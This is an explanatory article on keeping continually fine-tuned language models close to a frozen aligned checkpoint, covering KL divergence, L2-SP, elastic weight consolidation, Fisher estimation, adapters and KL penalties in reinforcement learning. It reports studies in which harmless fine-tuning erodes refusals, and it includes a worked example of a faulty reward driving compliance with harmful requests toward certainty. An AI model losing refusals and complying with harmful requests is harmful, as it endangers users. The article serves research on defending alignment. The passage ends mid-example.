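# Regularizing continual updates toward a frozen aligned reference model

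## What is held near what, and why would it drift?

Regularization toward a reference model is a way of training a neural network further while limiting how far it moves from a saved earlier version, called the reference model. Engineers add to the training objective a penalty that grows as the network moves away from the reference. With language models, the reference is often a version that its developers have already aligned, meaning they have trained it to refuse harmful requests, answer truthfully and follow instructions. The further training should teach the model something new without undoing that work. Without a penalty, it often undoes some of the alignment, even when the new data contain nothing objectionable.

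### From pretraining to repeated updates

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights (θ), and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions. Given a prompt x, the weights determine a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a response y gives the probability of the whole response. The probabilities of all possible responses make up the model's output distribution, π_θ(y | x). Distance in weights differs from distance in outputs because the outputs can be much more sensitive to some weights than to others.

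Training proceeds in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of prompts paired with responses to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a scorer grades them, and training raises the probability of those with high grades. The scorer may be a model of human preferences or an automatic check, such as running a program's tests. Developers usually align a model with some mixture of SFT and RL, then save the weights as the aligned checkpoint, θ₀.

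Someone then trains the model again, on a new task, on conversations with users or on a new source of reward. Each round, called an update cycle, starts from the current model θ_{t−1} and ends with a new version θ_t. An update can change all the weights, or it can use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the existing weights and train a small add-on to them. Adapters take few resources to train and restrict the changes that an update can make. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that adapters without any penalty protect alignment only partly. They softened the early loss of refusals, but the protection weakened as the amount of new data grew.

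Most of the best-known models are not yet updated in such cycles while in service. According to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, developers freeze a frontier model's weights at deployment, and a chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complains that labs throw away the data from deployment. He also describes the opposing bet that if models can take in enough text at once, nobody will need to write the lessons back into the weights.

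There is at least one commercial exception. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its deployed coding model, Composer, on signals from users' interactions and can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. The company described this practice in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site. But successive releases of a product need not form one long chain. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 is built on the same open checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which suggests that the company returns to a common starting point between major versions. Long chains of updates are therefore still unusual in deployed products, though Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, expect repeated adaptation to become more common. Single updates to aligned models are already routine, and even one can cause problems.

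### KL divergence

To say how far an updated model has moved in its outputs, one needs a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum is over all possible outputs y. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

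Take a harmful request to which only two responses are possible. The reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. After an update, the current model refuses with probability 0.6 and complies with probability 0.4. Then:

KL(reference || current) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226 nats

KL(current || reference) = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311 nats

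The two values differ because forward KL, KL(reference || current), averages the disagreement between the models over the reference's responses, while reverse KL, KL(current || reference), averages it over the current model's. Here the reverse value is larger because the current model now complies in 40% of cases, four times as often as the reference did.

A model has too many possible responses to list, so engineers estimate the KL divergence from sampled text or compute it token by token. Either way, the result applies only to the prompts used. A model can have zero divergence from its reference on arithmetic questions and a large divergence on requests for weapons advice.

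### Why further training disturbs aligned behaviour

In its simplest form, an ordinary training step computes the direction in which the loss on the new data falls fastest and moves the weights a little way along it:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L_new(θ)

Here η is the step size. Only the new data enter this formula. If a weight contributes both to solving algebra problems and to refusing harmful requests, the step changes it to improve the algebra, and the loss doesn't measure the effect on refusals. Researchers have known about this general phenomenon, called catastrophic forgetting, for more than 35 years. A network that learns something new overwrites what it learned before, often abruptly.

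Shared weights may also explain why the damage is uneven during a single update. Elcock and colleagues followed models through supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and programming and saw some behaviours, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence), worsen early and then partly recover. They suggest that the first steps disturb many shared features at once, while later steps are more specific to the task. However, the models' internal representations kept moving away from the starting point even while the measured behaviour improved.

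A model can drift even when its training data is harmless. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The model's attack success rate (the share of harmful requests it complied with) rose from 2.1% to 12.7%.

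Earlier work had suggested that alignment depends on a small number of directions in the space of weights. That space has billions of dimensions, so an update unrelated to safety should barely move the weights along them. If 1,000 directions out of eight billion matter, a random step puts on average about one part in eight million of its squared length into them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this reasoning holds for the first step and then fails. Because the loss surface is curved, the direction of steepest descent changes as the weights move, which can bend the path toward the sensitive directions even if it began at right angles to them.

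They argue that where the curvature couples the new task to the sensitive directions with strength γ, displacement along those directions grows early in training at least in proportion to γt², where t is the training time. The loss of alignment grows with the square of the displacement, multiplied by the sharpness of the alignment loss, λ (not the penalty strength, which uses the same letter). The loss of alignment is therefore of order λγ²t⁴, so doubling a short training run would multiply it by about sixteen. This applies only where such coupling exists, and its strength for a given task has to be measured.

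Guo and colleagues compared refusals with answers to science questions using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a parameter changes the model's output distribution. The most sensitive direction accounted for about 49% of the sensitivity they measured for refusals and 27% for the science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in one component of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for the science questions.

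They also found that an internal signal in favour of refusing still rose through the later layers of the fine-tuned model, but a stronger signal in favour of complying outweighed it. A few safety examples restored the refusals. "Forgetting" is therefore a somewhat misleading word for what happens to alignment, at least after a short update. The model can still represent a request as harmful, but the link from that representation to a refusal has weakened.

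### The elasticity account

Overwriting explains why a model moves, but not in which direction. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that further fine-tuning tends to return an aligned model toward its pretraining behaviour. They call this elasticity.

The argument treats a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits. A model of limited size must divide its capacity among the data sets it fits, and the larger sets get most of it. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a small new set. As D₃ grows, the model fits both D₁ and D₂ less well, but the fit to D₂ worsens faster by a factor on the order of |D₁|/|D₂|. With 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would degrade roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues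 compare this to two springs joined end to end and pulled by the same force. Each data set's size corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that data set corresponds to the stretch. Nearly all the stretching happens in the weaker alignment spring.

The theorem describes a model that compresses all three data sets jointly, but actual fine-tuning is sequential, and the model no longer sees the pretraining text or the alignment examples while it learns the new task. The derivation also relies on an assumption about how probability is spread over the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the experiments.

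Ji and colleagues tested resistance to leaving the original distribution by saving three successive snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then training earlier snapshots on the outputs of later ones and the reverse. Training later snapshots on the outputs of earlier ones gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). To test for rebound, they fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe or positive examples, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models with more positive training started higher and fell faster, then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This is decent evidence that alignment is easy to reverse, but data chosen to oppose the alignment would push a model away from it under almost any theory.

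Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested a case closer to harmless fine-tuning. They trained models first on safe responses and then on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with no particular bearing on safety. Safety still declined, and it did so faster in models whose safety examples had been more uniform. In the reverse experiment, models first trained to misbehave lost most of the misbehaviour within a few steps of training on benign data. Rebound thus affects both good and bad behaviour, and whatever a model has recently learned from a narrow set of examples seems easy to dislodge.

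Huang and colleagues took models whose safety scores had fallen back to the same baseline and trained them on safe responses again. The models that had originally been safety-trained for longer recovered faster, so the earlier training still had an effect that the scores did not measure. Elasticity alone does not explain this result. Their theory applies to supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and the models had at most eight billion parameters.

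Bach and colleagues looked directly for reversion to pretrained behaviour by measuring KL divergence from both the pretrained and the aligned model after training on different selections from Dolly. Training on the examples with the largest gradients left the Qwen model with a divergence of 0.14 from the pretrained version and 0.25 from the aligned one, while training on examples with middling gradients left it at 0.18 and 0.17. A Llama model showed the same ordering but stayed much closer to its aligned version throughout. These figures are consistent with a pull toward pretrained behaviour, but they do not establish that it is the main cause of drift. A penalty does not depend on knowing the cause, since it opposes movement away from the reference in any direction.

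### The general form of the penalty

What a developer would like to impose is a condition on behaviour: learn the new task, and stay within the region of weights where the model remains safe. Bach and colleagues write the problem down in this way and then explain why it is hard to enforce. Checking whether a model is still inside the region takes many safety evaluations, and their measure of safety has no gradient for training to follow. A distance from a saved model is a substitute that training can use at every step:

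total loss = task loss + strength × distance from the reference

If the penalty strength is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning, and if it is very large, the model barely moves and learns little. In between, training settles where moving slightly further would add at least as much penalty as it would reduce the loss on the new task. For the common distances, the penalty and its gradient are both zero at the reference, so the first gradient step from there is the same as it would be without the penalty, which restrains the model only once it has moved away.

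The formula does not specify how to measure distance. A weight-space penalty compares the two models' weights, and its strength is conventionally written λ. An output penalty compares their output distributions, usually by KL divergence, with strength β.

It also leaves open where the distance applies. A weight-space penalty may weight all parameters equally or some more heavily than others, and an output penalty needs a set of prompts. The choice of prompts matters because Springer and colleagues show that, if the aligned checkpoint behaves exactly as its developers intended, the loss of alignment equals the forward KL divergence from that checkpoint, averaged over the prompts that define the aligned behaviour. These prompts may be very different from those of the new task.

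In the standard formula for learning a sequence of tasks, as Bach and colleagues give it, the penalty at cycle t measures distance from θ_{t−1}, the model from the previous cycle, so the reference moves with every update. The alternative is to freeze the reference at θ₀, the original aligned checkpoint. The penalty on the tenth version of the model then measures its distance from θ₀ rather than its distance from the ninth version.

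## How does a penalty on the weights work?

The simplest weight-space penalty, L2-SP, is the same for a change of a given size in any weight. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) more heavily penalizes changes to the weights that matter most to earlier behaviour.

### L2-SP

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended L2-SP as the default penalty when adapting an image classifier to a new task. SP stands for "starting point". The training objective becomes:

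L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

At each step the penalty adds λ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ) to the gradient for weight i. This pulls the weight toward its reference value in proportion to its distance from that value.

Ordinary weight decay has the same form with zero in place of θ₀. Engineers use it to limit overfitting, and zero is a reasonable centre for a network that starts from random weights. Zero is a poor centre for a network that already works, because weight decay has a gradient of λθ₀ at the reference. It therefore moves the weights away from their saved values from the first step, even if the new data require no change.

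Li and colleagues compared the two penalties on a 101-layer network pretrained on images of either objects (ImageNet) or scenes (Places 365). They fine-tuned it to recognize indoor scenes, dog breeds or general objects, using 30 to 100 training images per class. L2-SP gave higher accuracy on the new task every time, by 1.1 points (86.4% against 85.3% on general objects) to 4.6 points (84.2% against 79.6% on indoor scenes).

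Li and colleagues then put the original output layer back and tested the networks on the task they had started from. After training on indoor scenes, the network with weight decay lost 24.1 points of its original 54.7% accuracy on Places 365, while the network with L2-SP lost 5.3. In the other three comparisons, the losses were 14 to 17 points with weight decay and 3.6 to 4.7 with L2-SP. Weight decay's pull toward zero may have caused some of its losses, so these gaps could overstate the advantage of L2-SP over fine-tuning with no penalty. But the penalties were tuned only for the new task, so the retention was a by-product.

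They also worked out where L2-SP leaves the weights if the loss on the new task is roughly quadratic. Along each principal direction of that loss, the solution is a weighted average of the new task's optimum and the reference:

θ = [h/(h + λ)] · θ_new + [λ/(h + λ)] · θ₀

Here h is the curvature of the new loss in that direction. With λ = 0.1, the model travels 91% of the way to the optimum where h = 1, and 9% of the way where h = 0.01. L2-SP therefore mainly suppresses the movements that help the new task least. The formula doesn't depend on the old task, so L2-SP lets the model move along directions that strongly affect both tasks.

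### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, based EWC on the observation that a large network has many settings of its weights that perform equally well on a given task. Some setting that solves the new task B therefore probably lies close to the one that solves the old task A, and the penalty should steer training toward it.

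The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the data for A and B are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant

The first term on the right is the negative of the ordinary loss on task B. The second term contains all the information about task A. It gives the probability of each setting of the weights after training on A, and it serves as the prior for task B. Nobody can compute this term exactly for a neural network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it in three steps.

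They begin by expanding it around θ₀, the weights at the end of training on A. If θ₀ is a peak of the probability, the slope there is zero, and the leading term that remains is the curvature:

log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant − ½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)(θⱼ − θ₀,ⱼ)

This is the logarithm of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on θ₀, and statisticians call the step a Laplace approximation. Next, they replace the curvature H with the Fisher information F, which needs only first derivatives and can never assign a negative cost to a change. The two coincide when the model's predicted distribution matches the data, as Kunstner, Hennig and Balles (2019) show in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. Finally, they discard every entry of F that links two different weights. A model with eight billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries in the full matrix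 and has eight billion on its diagonal. What remains is the EWC objective:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

EWC differs from L2-SP only in the factor Fᵢ, which lets the penalty pull some weights toward their reference values more strongly than others. If all the Fᵢ are equal, EWC is L2-SP. For a third task, one can add a second penalty of the same kind.

The definition of Fᵢ specifies how to compute it. Take a prompt x from the old data, draw a response y from the reference model, and compute how fast the log-probability of y changes as weight i changes. Square that number and average over prompts and responses:

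Fᵢ = E_x E_{y ~ π_θ₀} [ (∂ log π_θ(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)² ], evaluated at θ = θ₀

### The link to KL divergence

The Bayesian argument for EWC applies only loosely to an aligned language model. Reinforcement learning does not maximize the probability of a data set, so the aligned checkpoint need not be the peak of any p(θ | D_A). EWC has a second justification that doesn't require the checkpoint to be such a peak.

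Let d = θ − θ₀ be the change in the weights, and expand KL(reference || current) in powers of d. *FAdam* (2024) goes through the expansion term by term. The constant term is zero because a distribution has no divergence from itself. The linear term is also zero, since KL divergence is never negative and d = 0 is therefore a minimum. The second derivative at that point is the Fisher information matrix, which leaves:

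KL(reference || current) ≈ ½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ dᵢ dⱼ

Forward and reverse KL have the same leading term and differ only in third-order and higher terms, according to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014). Removing the off-diagonal entries from the right-hand side gives the EWC penalty at λ = 1. EWC therefore approximates an output penalty on the prompts used to estimate the Fisher, and it doesn't require running the reference model during training. Springer and colleagues showed that the loss of alignment equals forward KL on the prompts that define aligned behaviour, which suggests using those prompts to estimate the Fisher.

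A model with two weights shows how the choice of penalty changes the solution. The reference is at (0, 0), and the new task's loss, ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², is lowest when the weights sum to 2. Aligned behaviour in this example is nine times as sensitive to θ₁ as to θ₂, with F₁ = 0.09, F₂ = 0.01 and no off-diagonal entries. For a fair comparison, the strength of each penalty is set so that the weights sum to 1.8 in both solutions.

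| Penalty | λ | Solution (θ₁, θ₂) | New-task loss | Distance from reference | Approximate KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | 0.050 |
| L2-SP | 0.22 | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.02 | 1.27 | 0.041 |
| EWC | 12.3 | (0.18, 1.62) | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.015 |

L2-SP shortens the path without changing its direction. EWC puts most of the movement into the weight that alignment hardly depends on. The EWC model ends up further from the reference in weights than a model trained with no penalty, but its KL divergence is less than a third as large. The two values of λ differ by a factor of more than 50, so a strength chosen for one penalty may not suit another.

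Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in a real network that they trained to classify images of handwritten digits. For each further task, they scrambled the pixels in a new fixed order. Without a penalty, the network forgot the old task. A uniform penalty protected the old task but left too little freedom to learn the next one. With EWC, the network retained the old task and learned the new one. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title as the original paper, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly impairs learning of the new task.

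Importance weights don't always make so much difference. Li and colleagues also tried a Fisher-weighted version of L2-SP on their image tasks. It was no more accurate on the new tasks and reduced the accuracy lost on the old ones by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Their tasks all used photographs, whereas scrambled pixels require quite different early processing, so there may have been less conflict between old and new tasks for the importance weights to resolve.

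### Where the approximation fails

The expansion holds only near the reference. In the earlier example of a harmful request with two possible responses, if a single weight sets the log-odds of refusal and p is the probability of refusal, the Fisher information for that weight is p(1 − p). The quadratic estimate is then easy to compare with the true divergence.

| Refusal probability, reference → current | Quadratic estimate (nats) | True forward KL (nats) |
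|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.89 | 0.00051 | 0.00052 |
| 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.144 | 0.226 |
| 0.999 → 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.685 |

The estimate is good for a small change and about a third too low for the second one. The last row is the most worrying for alignment. A model that refuses almost every time has a very small p(1 − p), because a slight change to the weight barely alters its behaviour. EWC therefore treats the weight as unimportant. Its penalty for moving the model from near-certain refusal to refusing half the time is smaller than for the milder change in the row above, and underestimates the true divergence by a factor of about 29.

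Sensitivity can also change during training, as it did for refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiment. A Fisher estimate computed once at the reference would not reflect that change.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries causes a different error. Suppose the log-odds of refusal depend on the sum of two weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the outputs unchanged, but the diagonal penalty still penalizes both movements. Raising both by the same amount does change the outputs, but the diagonal penalty is only half of what the full matrix would give. If the log-odds depended on the sum of 1,000 weights, the diagonal penalty for raising them all equally would be a thousandth of the full one. A network stores much of what it has learned in combinations of weights, so this error may matter a good deal in practice.

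Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimate of which weights matter by adding noise to the weights of a network that had learned a single Atari game. Noise shaped to avoid weights with high Fisher values lowered the score less than uniform noise did, so the diagonal does contain information about importance. But when they confined the noise to directions that the estimate predicted would not change the outputs, the score fell as much as it had with the shaped noise. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, and that this is probably its main limitation.

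### Estimating importance for an aligned model

Applying EWC to alignment requires choosing data to represent the old task. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) treats safety alignment as task A and a customer's fine-tuning data as task B, with the safety-aligned model as the reference. EWC lowered the attack success rate in each of the paper's harmless tasks, though by widely varying amounts. The alignment data consisted of 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Both kinds would be useful in a Fisher estimate, because harmful prompts alone would identify the weights behind refusals but would not directly protect the model's willingness to answer innocent questions about sensitive subjects.

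The choice of data for the Fisher estimate can also deliberately leave some behaviour free to change. *Act on What You See* (2026) describes a robot-control model that first learns to move politely among people and then learns to slow down or stop before a collision. The Fisher estimate for the second stage uses only camera frames from safe situations, so the penalty helps preserve polite movement in those situations but does not directly constrain how the robot reacts to danger.

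A developer who downloads an open model seldom has its original alignment data. The Fisher information helps here because its definition requires prompts but no recorded answers, since the reference model generates the responses. Many implementations use recorded answers anyway, which gives the empirical Fisher.

The method used to compute F affects the results. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) ran EWC with five ways of computing F on CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, split into five successive tasks. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact diagonal and 83.3% with the empirical Fisher. Computing the exact diagonal on just 500 old examples gave 84.6% and took about two-thirds as long as the full exact computation. He recommends reducing computation by using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

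That advice is hard to follow with a language model because the exact method needs a separate gradient for every possible output. Van de Ven's tasks had two classes each, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position in a response. The practical alternative is to sample the response from the model. This scored 83.8% in his test, not clearly better than the empirical version.

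He also found that two popular software libraries average the gradients over a batch of examples before squaring them. Gradients of +3 and −3 then cancel to zero, although the average of their squares is 9. With careful tuning, this shortcut performed about as well as the empirical Fisher, but on a simpler digit benchmark it needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did. A published λ is therefore of little use without the code used to compute the Fisher values.

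### Memory and cheaper estimates

EWC stores the current value, reference value and importance of every weight. For a model with eight billion weights, the reference values and importances add 32 gigabytes at two bytes per number. L2-SP needs only the reference values, so it adds 16 gigabytes.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, looked for a cheaper measure of importance. Their method alternates between training a model to follow instructions and training it on human preferences, with a penalty in each stage to protect what the other stage taught. Instead of computing gradients over the old data, they record how far the weights moved while the model learned the old task. For each unit of parameters i, they take the mean squared change Cᵢ and set:

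Fᵢ = F_max · exp(Cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Cⱼ)

All the weights in a unit then share one number. On a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, training with the original EWC added to the scheme took 1.64 times as long as ordinary preference training and raised peak memory from 52.8 to 73.6 gigabytes. The per-unit version took 1.26 times as long and used 61.1 gigabytes. As judge, GPT-4 preferred the models' answers over reference answers 58.3% of the time with the original EWC and 58.1% with the per-unit version, compared with 54.2% for ordinary preference training.

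This is a good result for the computation required, but it may be weak evidence about importance weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by small amounts. Even if a unit's weights moved by 0.1 (root mean square), its C would be 0.01, and the formula would make it only 1% more important than a unit that had not moved. Unless the software rescales the changes first, the penalty would be almost uniform and close to L2-SP. The near tie with the original EWC would then suggest that most of the benefit comes from a simple pull toward the reference. The scores also measure the quality of answers, not the retention of refusals.

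How far a weight moves during alignment is an imperfect guide to its importance. If refusals rely on a feature the model learned in pretraining, such as the ability to recognize a request for a weapon, alignment training may have barely changed the weights behind it. A measure based on movement would then treat those weights as free to change.

Another possible shortcut is to reuse the optimizer's saved state from alignment training. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which *FAdam* interprets as a diagonal empirical Fisher. A developer who saved these averages would have a rough importance estimate without extra computation, but it would have the same cancellation problem as the batched shortcut.

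### When only an adapter is trained

Low-rank adapters reduce the memory problem. They add the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix W₀, so that W = W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, the rank Alssum and colleagues used, B and A together have 1/256 as many entries as W₀, so an EWC penalty on them needs correspondingly less storage.

The effect of a weight penalty depends on where the alignment is stored. If a developer attaches a fresh adapter to an aligned model, the reference corresponds to BA = 0. Ordinary weight decay on the adapter then pulls the model toward its aligned state, whereas in full fine-tuning it pulls the model away from that state. But if the adapter itself contains the alignment, as with the robot in *Act on What You See*, setting it to zero would remove the earlier training, so the penalty must instead pull the adapter toward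 its values at the end of the previous stage.

EWC has a further difficulty with fresh adapters, which in the standard set-up start with B at zero and A at random values. While B is zero, changing A doesn't affect the outputs, so every Fisher value computed for A at the reference is exactly zero. The penalty then doesn't restrain A at all, and it weights changes to B by a sensitivity that was correct only for the initial A. Different pairs of B and A can also have the same product, so a penalty on the separate factors may discourage changes that don't affect the model.

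*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) avoids this by penalizing the product. It divides the total change ΔW into a part that is critical for alignment, ΔW_A, and a part that serves the new task, and adds the following to the loss:

λ_A · ‖F^½ ΔW_A‖²

This penalty is a Fisher-weighted squared distance like EWC's, with zero change as its reference. A separate penalty stabilizes the task part, and another discourages overlap between the two parts. F must now capture the sensitivity of the full weight matrix, which uses up some of the memory that the adapter saved.

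## How does a penalty on the outputs work?

An output penalty directly measures how an update changes a model's behaviour, which a weight penalty only approximates, even with good importance values. During training, engineers run the reference model and the current model on the same text and compare the probabilities the two models assign to each next token. The weights can then move any distance, as long as the outputs on that text stay similar.

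### In supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token yₜ in a recorded response, given the prompt x and the tokens before it, y_<t. The penalized version adds a divergence at every position t:

L(θ) = Σₜ [ −ln π_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t) + β · KLₜ ]

KLₜ compares the two models' distributions over the whole vocabulary at that position. With forward KL, the loss at each position is lowest when the current model's distribution is a weighted average of the training data and the reference:

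π = (data + β · reference) / (1 + β)

Suppose the reference gives probability 0.2 to a token in the recorded response. Plain fine-tuning pushes that probability toward 1. With the penalty at β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the probability is (1 + 0.5 × 0.2)/1.5, or about 0.73. The penalty has the same effect as blending the reference's predictions into the training labels.

All the text in this calculation comes from a data set, so the penalty measures the model's drift from its reference on responses that someone else wrote. The model could match the reference on those responses and still differ on the ones it would generate itself. Developers can also compute the penalty on a separate set of prompts.

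### In reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the usual objective is to maximize:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ || π_ref)

Here r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. The divergence is reverse KL because the model trains on its own responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty splits into one charge per token:

β · [ln π_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t) − ln π_ref(yₜ | x, y_<t)]

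*Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training gives the standard way to estimate the divergence. The current model generates a response, and the program subtracts the reference's log-probability for each token from the current model's and adds up the differences. A single response gives only a rough estimate, which can even be negative. In the earlier example, the reference refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 and the current model refuses with probability 0.6. A sampled refusal gives an estimate of ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.41, and a sampled compliance gives ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39. Weighted by the current model's probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, these estimates average to the true reverse KL of 0.311 nats.

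A common alternative estimator computes ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ = π_ref(y)/π_θ(y). In this example it gives 0.09 for a refusal and 0.64 for a compliance. The average is again 0.311, but the estimate is never negative and varies less from sample to sample.

Another option is to sum over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of scoring only the sampled token. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) compared several formulas for the gradient of a reverse KL in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The full sum gave the most stable training and the best results, even though it ignores each token's effect on later positions. Correcting for this effect brought no measurable gain, and scoring only the sampled token gave noisier training and weaker control of the divergence.

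The strength β can change during training. Lambert describes how the first project to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β. The controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per adjustment. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same divergence, which made them easier to compare. Later recipes mostly went back to a small constant β.

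Some recent recipes have dropped the penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use no reference model. When his own group trained a model to operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. These decisions concern reward and numerical stability in long tasks, so they don't show that the penalty is useless for keeping refusals intact.

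### Obtaining the reference's outputs

Unlike EWC, an output penalty requires running the reference model during training, which adds computation for each batch. Storing the reference model takes as much memory as storing the reference values in L2-SP.

Low-rank adapters remove the need for the second copy because the base weights, W₀, stay frozen. The program runs the text once with the adapter on to get the current model's outputs, then again with it off to get the base model's. The base model is the aligned reference only if W₀ still holds the aligned weights. If a developer merges each finished adapter into W₀ before the next update cycle, switching off the new adapter recovers the previous version, θ_{t−1}, instead of the original checkpoint, θ₀.

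For a fixed set of texts, developers can instead compute the reference's outputs once and store them. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, full distributions take about 256 kilobytes per position, or 256 gigabytes for a million positions, so storing only the most probable tokens is more practical. Stored outputs don't work for reverse KL on fresh responses, because the responses change as the model changes.

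### The optimum

The penalized reinforcement learning objective has an exact solution if the model can represent any distribution. For a single prompt, the objective is:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

Define a new distribution by multiplying the reference's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then dividing by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

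Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves:

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π || π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π\*. Maximizing reward minus β times reverse KL is therefore the same as minimizing the reverse KL to π\*, which Lambert calls the reward-tilted reference.

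The exponential makes this optimum very sensitive to β. If a faulty scorer gives a reward of 1 for complying with a harmful request and 0 for refusing, the odds of compliance rise by a factor of exp(1/β).

| β | Factor on the odds | Compliance if the reference complies 10% of the time | Compliance if the reference complies 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.73% |
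| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 95.7% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Lambert gives 0.05 as the constant β in one current open-source training library. If the reference gave a response zero probability, no reward could raise it, but language models assign some probability to every sequence of tokens. Actual training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the table overstates what a short run would do. Even so, a small β offers little protection against a reward that consistently favours bad behaviour.

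In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpreted this formula in Bayesian terms. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and π\* is the posterior. In the first row of the table, the prior odds of compliance are 1 to 9 and the evidence multiplies them by 2.7, so the posterior probability is 23%. Training then amounts to variational inference, which searches a given family of distributions for the closest approximation to a posterior.

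On this reading, β determines how strongly the reward counts as evidence. At β = 0 the prior has no influence, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, however strange they are. The KL penalty therefore helps define a sensible target, rather than being a correction added to stabilize training. The penalty has limits, though, because errors in both the prior and the scorer carry over to the posterior.

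### Reverse and forward KL

Textbooks describe forward KL as mass-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of similar responses with high probability. Forward KL grows large if the current model stops producing responses that the reference often gives, and reverse KL grows large if the current model often produces responses that the reference would almost never give.

A reference model might respond to harmful requests in two main ways, both safe. Half the time it refuses briefly, and almost half the time it refuses and offers a harmless alternative. Model A has nearly stopped offering alternatives, while model B still gives both kinds of refusal but now complies in 30% of cases.

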